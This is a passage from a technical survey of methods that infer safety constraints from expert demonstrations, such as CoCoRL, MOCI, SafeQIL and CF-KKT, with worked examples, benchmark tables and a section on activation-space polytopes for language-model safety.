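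| Route | L1 | L2 | R1 | R2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated: L1, L2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Demonstrated: R1, R2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Splice: L1, R2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Splice: R1, L2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any mixture of the demonstrations uses L1 and L2 equally often. The splice always uses L1 and never L2, so it lies outside the hull. With a budget of 1, this caution is justified because both demonstrations are within the budget and the splice has a cost of 2.

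If the budget is zero and no cost is negative, the splice must be safe. Neither demonstrator would have driven on a forbidden road, so all four roads are permitted, and so is every route made from them. If the routes met at nine junctions, each would have ten stretches of road, and the two demonstrations would show that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes are safe. If the budget were positive but unknown, they would show only that mixtures of the two demonstrated routes are safe.

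The argument also works in an environment with random transitions if the observer knows the demonstrators' complete policies. Every possible outcome of a demonstrator's action is a state that the demonstrator can reach, and the demonstrator has a permitted action to take there. An agent that uses only demonstrated actions can therefore switch from one demonstrator's policy to another's at any state that both can reach.

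Mixtures include some policies that no demonstrator followed. A driver who flips a coin before each trip to choose between the two splices uses each road half the time, as does a driver who flips a coin between the two demonstrations. The first driver's expected cost is 1, so the policy is safe even though half of its trips cost 2.

### CoCoRL in a gridworld and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three adaptations of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The first infers a reward from each demonstration and adds the average of these rewards to the new reward. The second splits each inferred reward into an individual part and a shared penalty. The third receives the demonstrators' true rewards and infers a shared penalty. They also tested a baseline that stores the exact demonstrated policies and picks the best one for each new reward.

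Each gridworld had 100 cells, including 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times, under four constraints with random budgets. Over 100 random grids, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and their returns approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. The version of inverse reinforcement learning with the true rewards achieved high returns but violated the constraints. The other two versions became safe in the original task after enough demonstrations, but by then their returns were lower than CoCoRL's.

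Reusing the stored demonstrations worked exactly as well as CoCoRL, even when the goals moved. This is because a linear reward is highest at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstration, so in an unchanged environment CoCoRL just finds the best demonstrated policy. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) make this their main objection in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, arguing that an agent restricted to replaying earlier behaviour can't meaningfully generalise and may do very badly on a new task.

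The driving test seems to answer the objection. A simulated car approached a four-way intersection, with limits on speeding, following too closely, collisions and leaving the road. The demonstrators only turned left or right, but the new task was to go straight. CoCoRL learned to drive straight within the limits, which would not have been possible by reusing the stored demonstrations.

But the choice of features made this possible. To learn the constraints, Lindner and colleagues used only the four features for unsafe events and left out those for the car's direction. If they had included a feature for going straight, its value would have been zero in every demonstration, and so in every mixture, and the hull would have excluded the new task. By leaving it out, they assumed that going straight is not a cost in itself. A designer often knows such things, but the method didn't learn this from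 the demonstrations.

With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL earned high returns at the intersection. Inverse reinforcement learning also earned decent returns and mostly avoided crashes, which lower the reward anyway. It ignored limits that conflict with the reward, such as the speed limit, and violated them much more often when the task changed. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the learned penalty was no longer the right size. CoCoRL's results include some runs in which the optimiser found no policy inside the safe set, so the car stopped before the intersection, which is safe but earns nothing.

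### The same geometry in a language model

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) build directly on CoCoRL. They treat text generation as a CMDP in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). They look for a polytope in the model's activation space that contains the activations for safe text and excludes those for unsafe text.

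Computing a convex hull is impractical in so many dimensions, so Chen and colleagues train a classifier on examples that people or attack tests have labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier learns several flat boundaries that together form a polytope. Activations from safe text should fall inside every boundary, and those from unsafe text should fall outside at least one. When an activation falls outside the polytope during generation, their method moves it to a nearby point inside before the model chooses the next token.

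The experiments tested three models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters against nine methods of provoking harmful answers. The attacks succeeded much less often than they did against most rival defences, and scores on a test of general knowledge stayed the same. As a classifier, the polytope was 91%, 91% and 84% accurate on the three models, compared with 97%, 93% and 88% for an ordinary neural network of the same size. Its advantage is that its individual sides can be interpreted, and some came to specialise in particular kinds of harm.

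CoCoRL's guarantee doesn't apply to activations, because it relies on the cost of a mixture of policies being the average of their costs. A point halfway between two activations isn't a mixture of two behaviours, so it isn't guaranteed to be safe even if both activations are. Whether safe text forms a polytope is therefore an empirical question. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) tests whether flat boundaries are the best choice and reports that its learned boundaries converged to two planes. It presents this as suggestive evidence that a simple linear description is enough in that setting.

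### Several tasks with known rewards

An observer who knows the reward in every task can learn more than a set of safe mixtures, because the observer can tell what each expert gave up. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed this problem for robots that share an environment. Its method generates trajectories that would have earned more reward than the demonstrations, treats them as unsafe, and searches for a forbidden region that would explain why they are all unsafe. Kim and colleagues point out that the method has to sample uniformly from all the better trajectories, which is difficult in high-dimensional problems.

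The known rewards matter because a place that is irrelevant to one task may be central to another. Suppose an unconstrained agent would enter a certain cell on 1% of trips in one task and 50% in another. Ten trips that avoid the cell raise the likelihood of a ban by a factor of 1.1 in the first task and 1,024 in the second. Further tasks can also show that a cell is permitted, since under a hard constraint a single visit by any expert rules out a ban.

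With only one task, methods tend to infer constraints that forbid too much. In a 2022 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, most methods matched the expert's behaviour well, but the forbidden sets they recovered were usually too large. Penalising the size of the set helped only a little.

Kim and colleagues frame the inference as a game between a constraint and a set of policies, one for each task:

1. For every task, train a policy to maximise the known reward within a budget of zero under the current candidate cost.
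2. Choose a new cost that is as high as possible for these policies compared with the experts, among the candidates that keep every expert within the budget. This choice takes all earlier rounds into account.
3. Repeat, and keep the cost that does best on data set aside for validation.

Each task has its own λ, so the penalty can grow when a task makes violations more tempting. Kim and colleagues note that the counterexample to a shared penalty therefore doesn't apply to their method. In that example, a cost on the second action makes the coin flip optimal if λ is 0 in one task and 1 in the other. But if only the first action earns a reward in a further task, the coin flip is optimal only with a penalty on the first action, which no positive multiple of the same cost can provide. An agent with two separate limits may therefore need two learned costs.

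The costs in their theory range from −1 to 1, so a budget of zero doesn't amount to a ban.

### How many tasks identify the constraint

A budget adds a flat boundary to the polytope of occupancy measures. An expert who gives up reward because of the budget must lie on that boundary, and enough such experts at different points determine where it is. In the two-state world, the boundary is a line across the triangle, so two such experts are enough.

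Kim and colleagues claim that one expert for each state-action pair identifies the cost up to its scale, provided that the experts are optimal, the budget restricts each of them, and none of their occupancy measures is a mixture of the others. In a grid with 36 cells and four actions, that would be 144 experts. But they overlook potential shaping of the cost, which no number of experts in the same environment can rule out, so the observer can at best recover the cost up to scale and shaping. In the same grid, that takes 108 suitable experts, because the 36 flow equations leave 144 − 36 = 108 dimensions.

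Kim and colleagues regard full identification as too strong a goal, since an agent only needs to know the constraint in places it may reach during its tasks. They prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With enough tasks, an agent trained under the learned constraint will do nearly as well as the experts and be nearly as safe, on average over new tasks. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the square of the length of a run. The experts needn't be optimal, but they must satisfy the true constraint on average, and that constraint must be among the candidates.

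### Recovering the walls of a maze

Kim and colleagues first tested single tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had a limit on its speed or position. When they allowed only linear constraints on the relevant variable, the method recovered the true limit. When they added noise to the expert's actions, the method no longer recovered the limit exactly, but the learned policy was as safe as the expert and got more reward.

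The multi-task test used the same kind of robot in a maze with ten goals. The learner could walk through the walls, but each step inside one had a hidden cost of 1. It approximately recovered the layout of the maze from demonstrations for all ten goals. A constraint network trained on a single goal learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and then averaging their outputs or taking the highest also failed. The demonstrations have to be pooled during training so that those for one goal can correct false walls inferred from those for another.

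The policies matched the experts' reward and safety after one round, but Kim and colleagues had first trained each policy to copy the expert. The recovered maze is therefore better evidence for the method, although the test covered only one layout and three random seeds.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* applies the multi-task method to control barrier functions, which controllers use to keep a system within a safe set of states.

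### Inferring both at once

Some methods try to recover the reward and the constraint together. Das and Chattopadhyay (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning With Constraint Recovery*, do this for a CMDP with a budget, using demonstrations of one optimal policy. Under the maximum entropy principle, the joint problem is not convex, so a search may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. They split the problem into convex sub-problems and alternate between them, using exponentiated gradient descent for each update. This method multiplies the values by exponential factors, which keeps them positive.

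Das and Chattopadhyay demonstrate the algorithm in a gridworld. The demonstrations there come from one task, so a good fit can't show that the algorithm has found the true split between reward and penalty. Any division of r − λc that respects the budget fits equally well, as with the four explanations of the driver's choices. Choosing among these divisions requires assumptions about the form of the reward and the cost.

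*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations from experts who have different preferences but share a hard constraint. The observer knows how many types of expert there are, but not which type produced each trajectory. Each type's reward is a weighted sum of the same known features.

Their method, MOCI, repeats three steps:

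1. Estimate the probability that each trajectory came from each type. If a trajectory has a probability of 0.20 under one type and 0.02 under another, and the types are equally common, it belongs to the first with probability 0.20 / 0.22, or 91%.
2. Update each type's reward weights by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, counting each trajectory in proportion to these probabilities.
3. Add forbidden states by the greedy search described earlier, choosing only from states that no expert of any type visited.

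Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids with grass, rocks and water. One type of expert preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter the water. From 20 trajectories, the method recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, along with some harmless cells that nobody had visited.

On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI recovered the constraint with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for the classifier-based method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A further test suggests that separating the two types does not explain the lower error. Shah and colleagues ran MOCI on the same mixed data with only one type allowed, and averaged the results over 50 sets of demonstrations.

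| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the constraint | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Share of inferred bans that were real | 86% | 87% |
| Share of real bans found | 94% | 96% |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs: the standard deviation of the error was above 0.03. Modelling two types fitted the trajectories slightly better but hardly changed the inferred constraint. Most of the improvement over the older methods must therefore come from something else.

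The test also doesn't resolve the original ambiguity between a ban and a dislike. MOCI banned the water and also gave it a negative reward for both types of expert. Since neither type could enter the water, the demonstrations don't show whether they would have wanted to. A third type that liked water but still walked around it would have made the ban much easier to distinguish from a dislike.

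## Telling a forbidden state from one that was never visited

Any method that learns from safe demonstrations can make MOCI's mistake of banning harmless cells, because they contain examples of what is allowed and none of what isn't. A state may be missing from them for several reasons:

- A rule forbids it.
- It offers no reward, so the expert has no reason to go there.
- The expert can't easily reach it from the starting states.
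- The expert sometimes goes there, but happened not to in the recorded runs.

Suppose a warehouse robot's demonstrations never enter a storeroom. A learner that wrongly bans the storeroom will make the robot fail at any task that needs something from inside, while one that wrongly permits it will let the robot go in as soon as a task makes that worthwhile. Someone will probably notice when the robot breaks the rule. A mistaken ban can last indefinitely, because a robot that never enters the storeroom gathers no evidence that entry is allowed.

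### A probability for each ban

A maximum likelihood method returns one constraint and doesn't indicate how certain that constraint is. A Bayesian method starts with a prior probability for each possible constraint and updates it on the demonstrations. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown proposed methods of this kind in 2022.

For a ban on a single cell, the update is short. Let q be the prior probability of the ban, and let F be the factor by which the ban raises the likelihood of the demonstrations, (1/(1 − p))ᴺ in a deterministic environment. The probability of the ban is then

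qF / (qF + 1 − q).

The table uses a prior of 10%. Its first column gives p, the chance that an agent free to enter the cell would do so on a given trip.

| Chance of entering if free | After 10 trips that avoid the cell | After 100 trips that avoid the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 24% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 11% | 23% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the agent would never enter the cell even if it were allowed, so the demonstrations provide no evidence about whether the cell is forbidden, and the probability that it is forbidden stays at its prior value.

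People can supply evidence that demonstrations lack. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) infer a distribution over constraints from a user's preferences between groups of demonstrations. The user can prefer one group by a wider margin than another, which gives information about how serious each violation is. They suggest using the remaining uncertainty to choose what to ask the user next.

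### Confidence levels and two kinds of uncertainty

An agent still has to decide which cells to avoid. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that takes a confidence level from the user and returns a constraint that, with at least that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

An agent that accepts at most a 5% chance that a permitted cell is really forbidden has to ban the cells in all four rows of the table above. If bans on different cells are independent under the prior, more trips that avoid those cells won't change this, because avoiding a cell can never lower the probability that it is forbidden below the prior of 10%. A single trip through a cell lowers that probability to zero.

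Requiring high confidence can therefore leave the agent with little it is allowed to do. The second part of the method checks whether there are enough demonstrations to infer a constraint that meets the confidence level and still allows a policy with the desired reward. If there aren't, the user collects more, which lets the method infer a looser constraint at the same confidence level. The guarantee assumes that the experts are optimal.

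More demonstrations can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment. More recorded runs of the robot on the pier can show whether a rule closes one of the lanes, but the robot will still slip on 10% of its moves. A learner that confuses the two kinds of uncertainty might endlessly collect demonstrations of a slippery lane.

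In 2024, Xu and Liu proposed a method that models both. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), the method produces risk-sensitive constraints by tracking the distribution of future outcomes, and performs well when demonstrations are few or random. Zhang and colleagues object that both this method and the confidence-aware one still need the learner to collect data by acting in the environment.

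### Treating unvisited states as unlabelled

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from labelled examples of one class and unlabelled examples of both classes. Here, the demonstrated states are the positive examples because they are known to be permitted. The states that a high-reward policy visits are unlabelled. Some of these are forbidden, but a trajectory that breaks a rule also passes through many harmless states.

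Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, use distance to decide which ones to label. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy under the current constraint and run it from the same starting points as the demonstrations.
2. Keep only the trajectories that earn more than the matching demonstration.
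3. Label a state on these trajectories as forbidden if it is farther than a set threshold from the nearest demonstrated states.
4. Train a classifier to separate these states, and those found in earlier rounds, from the demonstrated ones.

The threshold is used in place of evidence about the states between the expert's path and the forbidden region. At a threshold of zero, almost every state that the policy enters but the expert never visited counts as forbidden. Peng and Billard acknowledge that the threshold can be difficult to choose. For a simulated robot with 18 state variables, they set it by assuming that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visited were forbidden.

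In one test, a robot arm had to reach a goal without touching some tall cylinders, and the learner saw ten demonstrations. The trained agent broke the true constraint on only 0.5% of steps. The region the learner inferred to be forbidden covered 94% of the true forbidden region but was about twice as large, and only 48% of it was really forbidden. A variant that steers a simple controller around the inferred region broke the constraint on 0.15% of steps, and 42% of its inferred region was really forbidden.

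The method did better with a limit on the arm's velocity. From 30 demonstrations, it produced agents that broke the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28% for the classifier-based method of Anwar and colleagues. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) takes a related approach, first training a classifier to separate demonstrated from unlabelled states and then moving the classifier's decision threshold.

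### Choosing which demonstrations to request

An observer who can ask the expert for more demonstrations can direct them toward uncertain regions. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose the start and goal of each new demonstration to make the expert's path as informative as possible.

A shortest path around an obstacle presses against it like a taut string. Wherever the expert's path touches an unknown constraint in this way, the conditions for an optimum reveal the direction of the boundary. The method, GP-ACL, uses these points of contact as follows:

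1. Fit a Gaussian process to the points of contact. This is a probability distribution over functions, which gives an estimate of the constraint everywhere and a measure of its uncertainty.
2. Draw several possible constraints from it, and find the most uncertain point on the boundary of each.
3. Pick a start and a goal for which the shortest permitted path would probably press against that point.
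4. Ask the expert for that path, add it to the data and repeat.

The learner doesn't know the shape of the obstacle, so the method uses two versions of step 3, one suited to a boundary that bulges outwards and one to a boundary that curves inwards.

Qiu and colleagues compared GP-ACL with a baseline that picks starts and goals at random. They checked the learned constraints at sample points in simulations of a unicycle and a 12-variable quadcopter. The table gives the share of points each method misclassified.

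| Task | Points checked | GP-ACL | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 2,500 | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 2,500 | 0% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, third constraint | 2,500 | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass shape | 27,000 | 0.81% | 5.77% |

On the unicycle tasks, the difference came mainly from points near the edges of obstacles, where the random demonstrations left gaps. GP-ACL also made fewer errors with a seven-joint robot arm, in simulation and on real hardware. These tests measure the accuracy of the constraint, not the reward or violations of an agent trained under it.

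The method requires a demonstrator who can start and finish wherever the learner specifies, which suits a robot arm in a laboratory better than recorded traffic. Its user must also know the dynamics and what the expert is minimising. If the expert's path bends for some other reason, the method may misclassify the bend as contact with an obstacle.

### Staying cautious without inferring a constraint

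Papadopoulos and Vouros's method, SafeQIL, estimates how familiar each state is and makes the agent pessimistic about unfamiliar ones, rather than trying to work out where the boundary lies.

A discriminator network estimates φ(s), the probability that state s came from the demonstrations. The method weights updates from the ordinary task reward by φ and updates from a second reward, log φ(s), by 1 − φ, so the agent gradually shifts from the first to the second as states become less familiar. The second reward is −0.7 when φ is 0.5 and −4.6 when φ is 0.01. An agent that has entered unfamiliar states can still do well by returning to familiar ones, whereas a method that rates whole trajectories may give the entire run a low rating after one unfamiliar step.

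SafeQIL also limits the value of actions in unfamiliar states. For each such state it looks up the closest demonstrated state, and penalises any estimate above the value of the expert's step there. This is meant to stop the agent from imagining large rewards in places the expert never went. (The printed formula picks the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, although the text describes the closest.)

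Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of safety benchmarks, with 40 human demonstrations for each task. In Goal and Circle, a simple robot must avoid hazards or stay within boundaries. In Button and Push, a car must press buttons or push an object. The baselines were VICRL (which learns a distribution over constraints), a version of GAIL, and Anwar and colleagues' method with two groups of settings. Each table cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

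| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34 | 27.1 / 29 | −3.8 / 70 | −0.6 / 57 |
| Anwar and colleagues, first settings | 23.2 / 63 | 28.4 / 178 | 0.3 / 222 | 0.0 / 203 |
| Anwar and colleagues, second settings | −0.5 / 43 | 8.2 / 34 | −15.8 / 146 | 1.2 / 179 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63 | 26.3 / 5 | −14.1 / 35 | −9.1 / 56 |
| GAIL | 7.2 / 45 | 11.9 / 34 | 0.1 / 98 | 0.8 / 88 |
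| No constraint | 27.5 / 49 | 58.8 / 392 | 19.5 / 299 | 1.5 / 245 |
| Human | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL cut cost by 30% to 93% compared with the unconstrained agent and had the lowest cost of any method on Goal. On Circle, VICRL earned almost the same reward as SafeQIL at less than a fifth of the cost. On Button and Push, SafeQIL's reward was below zero, so it avoided many violations without doing the task. No learner came close to the human, who completed all four tasks with zero cost.

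Papadopoulos and Vouros rank the methods by the percentage of cost removed for each percent of reward lost. On Button, GAIL scores slightly higher than SafeQIL, at 0.68 against 0.64. SafeQIL scores higher, at 0.39 against 0.34, only when the comparison penalises results that vary between training runs. Both differences are weak evidence that one method is better, because each method had three runs and SafeQIL's cost was 70 ± 73.

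They also removed parts of the method one at a time on the Goal task. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the cost rose from 34 to 45. Without the extra training on demonstrations, the cost fell to 8, but the reward dropped from 5.3 to −3.7. Removing the limit on values lowered the average cost slightly, to 29, but made the cost vary much more between runs.

### Generating the alternatives that the expert turned down

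Zhang and colleagues' method, CF-KKT, infers a constraint by comparing the expert's actions with alternatives. It takes a 24-step stretch of a demonstration and makes 64 versions of it with random changes to the expert's actions. It then runs these versions and the expert's own actions through its learned model of the dynamics and scores each by its reward, including an estimate of the reward after the last step. The method treats any version that scores higher than the expert's as an example of forbidden behaviour.

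This is provably correct if the expert is globally optimal and both the model and the estimate of future reward are exact. If a higher-scoring version broke no rule, the expert could have followed it for 24 steps and then continued in the best permitted way, for a higher total. An optimal expert would have done that, so the version must break a rule somewhere.

The proof doesn't show which step breaks the rule. CF-KKT therefore raises the average constraint value along the whole stretch, which can mark harmless states as forbidden. On five simulated robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues checked the selected stretches against the true constraints, which the learner never saw. Between 92% and 100% of the stretches contained a violation, and 75% to 100% of the states in them were forbidden.

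The other part of CF-KKT applies approximate optimality conditions to the expert's own data. Zhang and colleagues trained constraints with each part alone and with both. The table gives the percentage of moves in a separate dataset that each constraint allowed.

| Task | Truly permitted | Generated alternatives only | Expert's data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
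| Ant, joint limit | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, wall | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With only the generated alternatives, the learner forbade everything. The resulting HalfCheetah agent never broke the rule but had a return of −3, compared with 2,338 when the method also used the expert's data. With only the expert's data, the learned constraint was too permissive on four of the five tasks. Using both gave the constraint closest to the true one on average, but it was too strict on every task.

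The percentages also don't show whether a constraint forbids the moves it should. For the wall in HalfCheetah, the full method gave a forbidden state a higher score than a permitted one 99% of the time. For the joint limit in Ant and the foot angle in Hopper, it did so only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The main baseline was ICSDICE, the earlier method for fixed datasets. The table gives the average number of steps with a violation per 1,000-step run.

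| Task | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint limit | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah, wall | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT earned more reward than ICSDICE on the Ant joint task (2,449 against 2,265) and on Hopper (454 against 420), and less on the other three. It learned its constraints from 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps from worse policies. However, Zhang and colleagues trained the final agents for both methods on that larger dataset, after removing the steps that each learned constraint marked as unsafe. CF-KKT therefore did without unsafe data only when learning its constraints.

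In four simulated mazes, the regions that CF-KKT marked as forbidden also matched the true obstacles better. The overlap, measured as the area shared by both divided by the area covered by either, averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. For every method, Zhang and colleagues marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as forbidden, so the comparison tests whether a method puts the obstacles in the right places but not whether it estimates their size correctly.

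An agent that planned its route with the CF-KKT constraint spent 4% to 9% of its steps inside an obstacle, compared with 14% to 21% under ICSDICE. Some of these violations came from the controller cutting corners. Even with the true map, the agent spent up to 6% of its steps inside an obstacle.

### When the detour was a mistake

All these methods treat the expert's route as evidence of what the expert was allowed to do, which is sound only if the expert had a good reason for choosing it. Suppose a driver is allowed to take a short route with a reward of 10, but misses the turning and takes a long route with a reward of 9. An observer who had assigned a 1% prior probability to a ban on the short route would now raise that probability, even though there is no ban.

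An observer who assumes β = 1 expects an unrestricted driver to take the long route 27% of the time, so seeing that route once raises the probability of a ban only to 3.6%. With β = 10, the observer expects it about once in 22,000 trips, and the same observation raises the probability to 99.6%, even if the driver simply missed a turn.

Occasional mistakes matter less when there are many demonstrations, because a later trip along the short route rules out the ban. More demonstrations help less when the driver may be acting out of habit. If the driver takes the long route ten times, with β = 1 and independent choices, the probability of a ban reaches 99.98%. But if 5% of drivers choose a route once and then repeat it, an observer who allows for this puts the probability at 43%, and further trips along the long route hardly change it.

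Peng and Billard allow for a somewhat careless expert by reducing the policy's reward by a fraction δ before comparing it with the demonstration's. With δ = 0.15, the short route counts as 8.5, below the 9 that the driver earned, so the method draws no conclusion from the detour. It would draw none even if the short route were forbidden, because with this tolerance it cannot detect a rule that reduces the expert's reward by so little.

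Their formula also works only for positive rewards. In the cylinder task, the reward was minus the path length and δ was 0.03. If the demonstration is 10 metres long, a 10.2-metre path scores 0.97 × (−10.2) = −9.9. This is higher than the demonstration's reward of −10, so the rule as written treats a slightly longer path as suspicious.

CF-KKT has no such tolerance. If a permitted route would have earned more reward than the expert's, the generated alternatives may include it, and the method will label it forbidden. One of Zhang and colleagues' simpler tests suggests how large such errors can be. Given that there was a wall behind a robot, the learner had to estimate the wall's position from one expert run. For HalfCheetah, the estimate was −2.98 and the true position −3. For Ant, whose demonstrations fitted the conditions for an optimum less well, the estimate was −2.05, so the method would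 have labelled almost a full unit of free space forbidden.

An expert can also look careless because the observer has the reward slightly wrong. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a learned approximation, violations on the Ant joint task rose from 15 steps per run to 89. Training the approximation to match the true reward's slopes as well as its values reduced violations to 67 steps.

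Human demonstrators add a further difficulty because their strategies change. Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of their tests with 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations instead of 40, and nearly all the methods generally did worse. They suspect that the demonstrator, who recorded the runs over several days, had begun to handle the same situations differently. They propose giving the learner a memory of the run so far, so it can recognise which strategy the demonstrator was using.

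## Whether a learned constraint carries over to new tasks and dynamics

Most tests of learned constraints so far used the same environment as the demonstrations. An agent that only has to repeat the expert's task there could instead copy the expert or learn a penalty that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. Liu and colleagues say that inferred constraints can also generalise across environments. A new environment may change the reward, the dynamics or both, and each kind of change affects penalties and constraints differently.

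### The case for learning a penalty

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), argue that inferring a constraint from one task is an unnecessarily complicated way to learn a penalty. The usual ICRL problem has three nested levels:

max over c of max over λ of min over π of [J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)]

Here J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy. The inner minimum compares the expert with the best policy for the reward r − λc. It is zero if the expert is optimal for that reward and negative otherwise.

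Their theorem removes the middle level when the set of candidate costs includes every non-negative multiple of each cost c in it. λ can then be fixed at 1 without loss of generality, because the learner can choose λc as the cost directly. The problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

The condition excludes the classifier of Anwar and colleagues, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. A network that represents the penalty directly needs outputs that can grow. Hugessen and colleagues first tried limiting them to between 0 and 20, which strictly breaks the condition, and then replaced the limit with three changes:

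- A regularisation term pushes the penalty towards zero, but only at states the expert visited. Elsewhere it can grow.
- Two separate networks estimate future reward and future penalty, because the reward stays fixed during training while the penalty keeps changing.
- The learner periodically resets the last layer of the network that estimates future penalty, so that it adapts faster.

### Tests on five simulated robots

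Hugessen and colleagues tested these methods on the five robot tasks from the 2022 benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues, with five training runs per task. They compared the methods mainly with the benchmark's version of Anwar and colleagues' method.

Averaged over the tasks, the version with all three changes collected significantly more reward before its first violation than the ICRL method did, on all four summary statistics. Its share of runs with a violation was also significantly lower on three of the four. Most of the gain in reward over the simplest version came from the regularisation term. Neither of the other two changes helped alone, and together they helped only slightly.

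The results for individual tasks are less clear. In three of the five tasks, at least one penalty method earned clearly more reward than the ICRL method at a similar violation rate. In the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped. Hugessen and colleagues tried five versions of the penalty method, so picking the best one for each task after the fact favours the penalty.

Earlier work had found ICRL more robust to bad demonstrations. A later test used HalfCheetah datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's runs broke the constraint. The penalty method earned more reward on average than ICRL in all three cases, but the difference was significant only at 20%. Both methods ended with almost no violations.

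The two methods trained their policies with different algorithms, which could explain some of the difference. Hugessen and colleagues tried to rerun the ICRL method with their own algorithm, but none of six settings worked well on every task. They conclude that a penalty can compete with a constraint but don't claim that it is always better. Their method was also easier to tune, since they adjusted only the penalty network's learning rate for each task, whereas earlier ICRL methods had many settings to tune.

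### When the reward changes

In the opening example, the short route through the barred state yields a reward of 10 and the detour yields 9. A penalty of 2 for entering the state lowers the short route to 8, so the penalised agent takes the detour, as does an agent that obeys a ban. If the detour's reward later drops to 7, the agent that obeys the ban still takes the detour, but the penalised agent switches to the short route, which is still worth 8 to it.

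A penalty of 1,000 would have prevented this, but the demonstrations don't show that the penalty must be that large, since any penalty above 1 explains a perfectly rational expert's detour. Training also does little to raise the penalty further once the learner's policy avoids the state, because the policy no longer produces examples that would push the penalty up. The learned penalty is therefore likely to be just large enough for the original task.

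Hugessen and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that a function learned as a penalty can serve as a cost in a new task, with a new λ to enforce the limit. In the example, the learner would discard the number 2 and keep only the fact that the state has a positive cost, which is enough to ban the state when the budget is zero.

The same idea works for a positive budget. In the three-route example, the short route has a penalty of 3 and the expert takes it on 9% of trips, so the average penalty is 0.27 per trip. An agent that treats the penalty as a cost with a budget of 0.27 will take the short route on at most 9% of trips, even if that route's reward rises.

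This reuse requires a function that is positive where the constraint applies and zero elsewhere. A bonus of 2 for the detour would explain the expert's behaviour as well as a penalty of 2 for the short route, but it would leave no cost to turn into a ban. Hugessen and colleagues therefore favour penalties that are never negative. A zero budget would also ban harmless states with small positive values, so a learner would need a threshold to ignore those values.

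### Corrected rewards and inferred costs

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally compares two approaches. The first, which the paper calls inverse reward correction, looks for a correction Δ that makes the expert's policy optimal for the reward r + Δ without any constraint. The second, inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), looks for a cost under which the expert's policy is optimal among the policies that satisfy the constraint.

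Each approach can be described by the full set of solutions that fit the expert. A reward correction Δ fits if, under r + Δ, every action the expert takes is as good as following the expert's policy and no unused action is better. A cost function fits if it belongs to the feasible cost set from Yue, Li and Liu's 2024 paper, which requires a cost on every unused action that would have earned more reward than the expert's.

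They then ask how much data each set requires. The learner may query any state and action, and sees both where the action leads and what the expert would do in that state. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for an error of ε is at most of the order of

4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) for corrections, and

γ²K²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) for costs,
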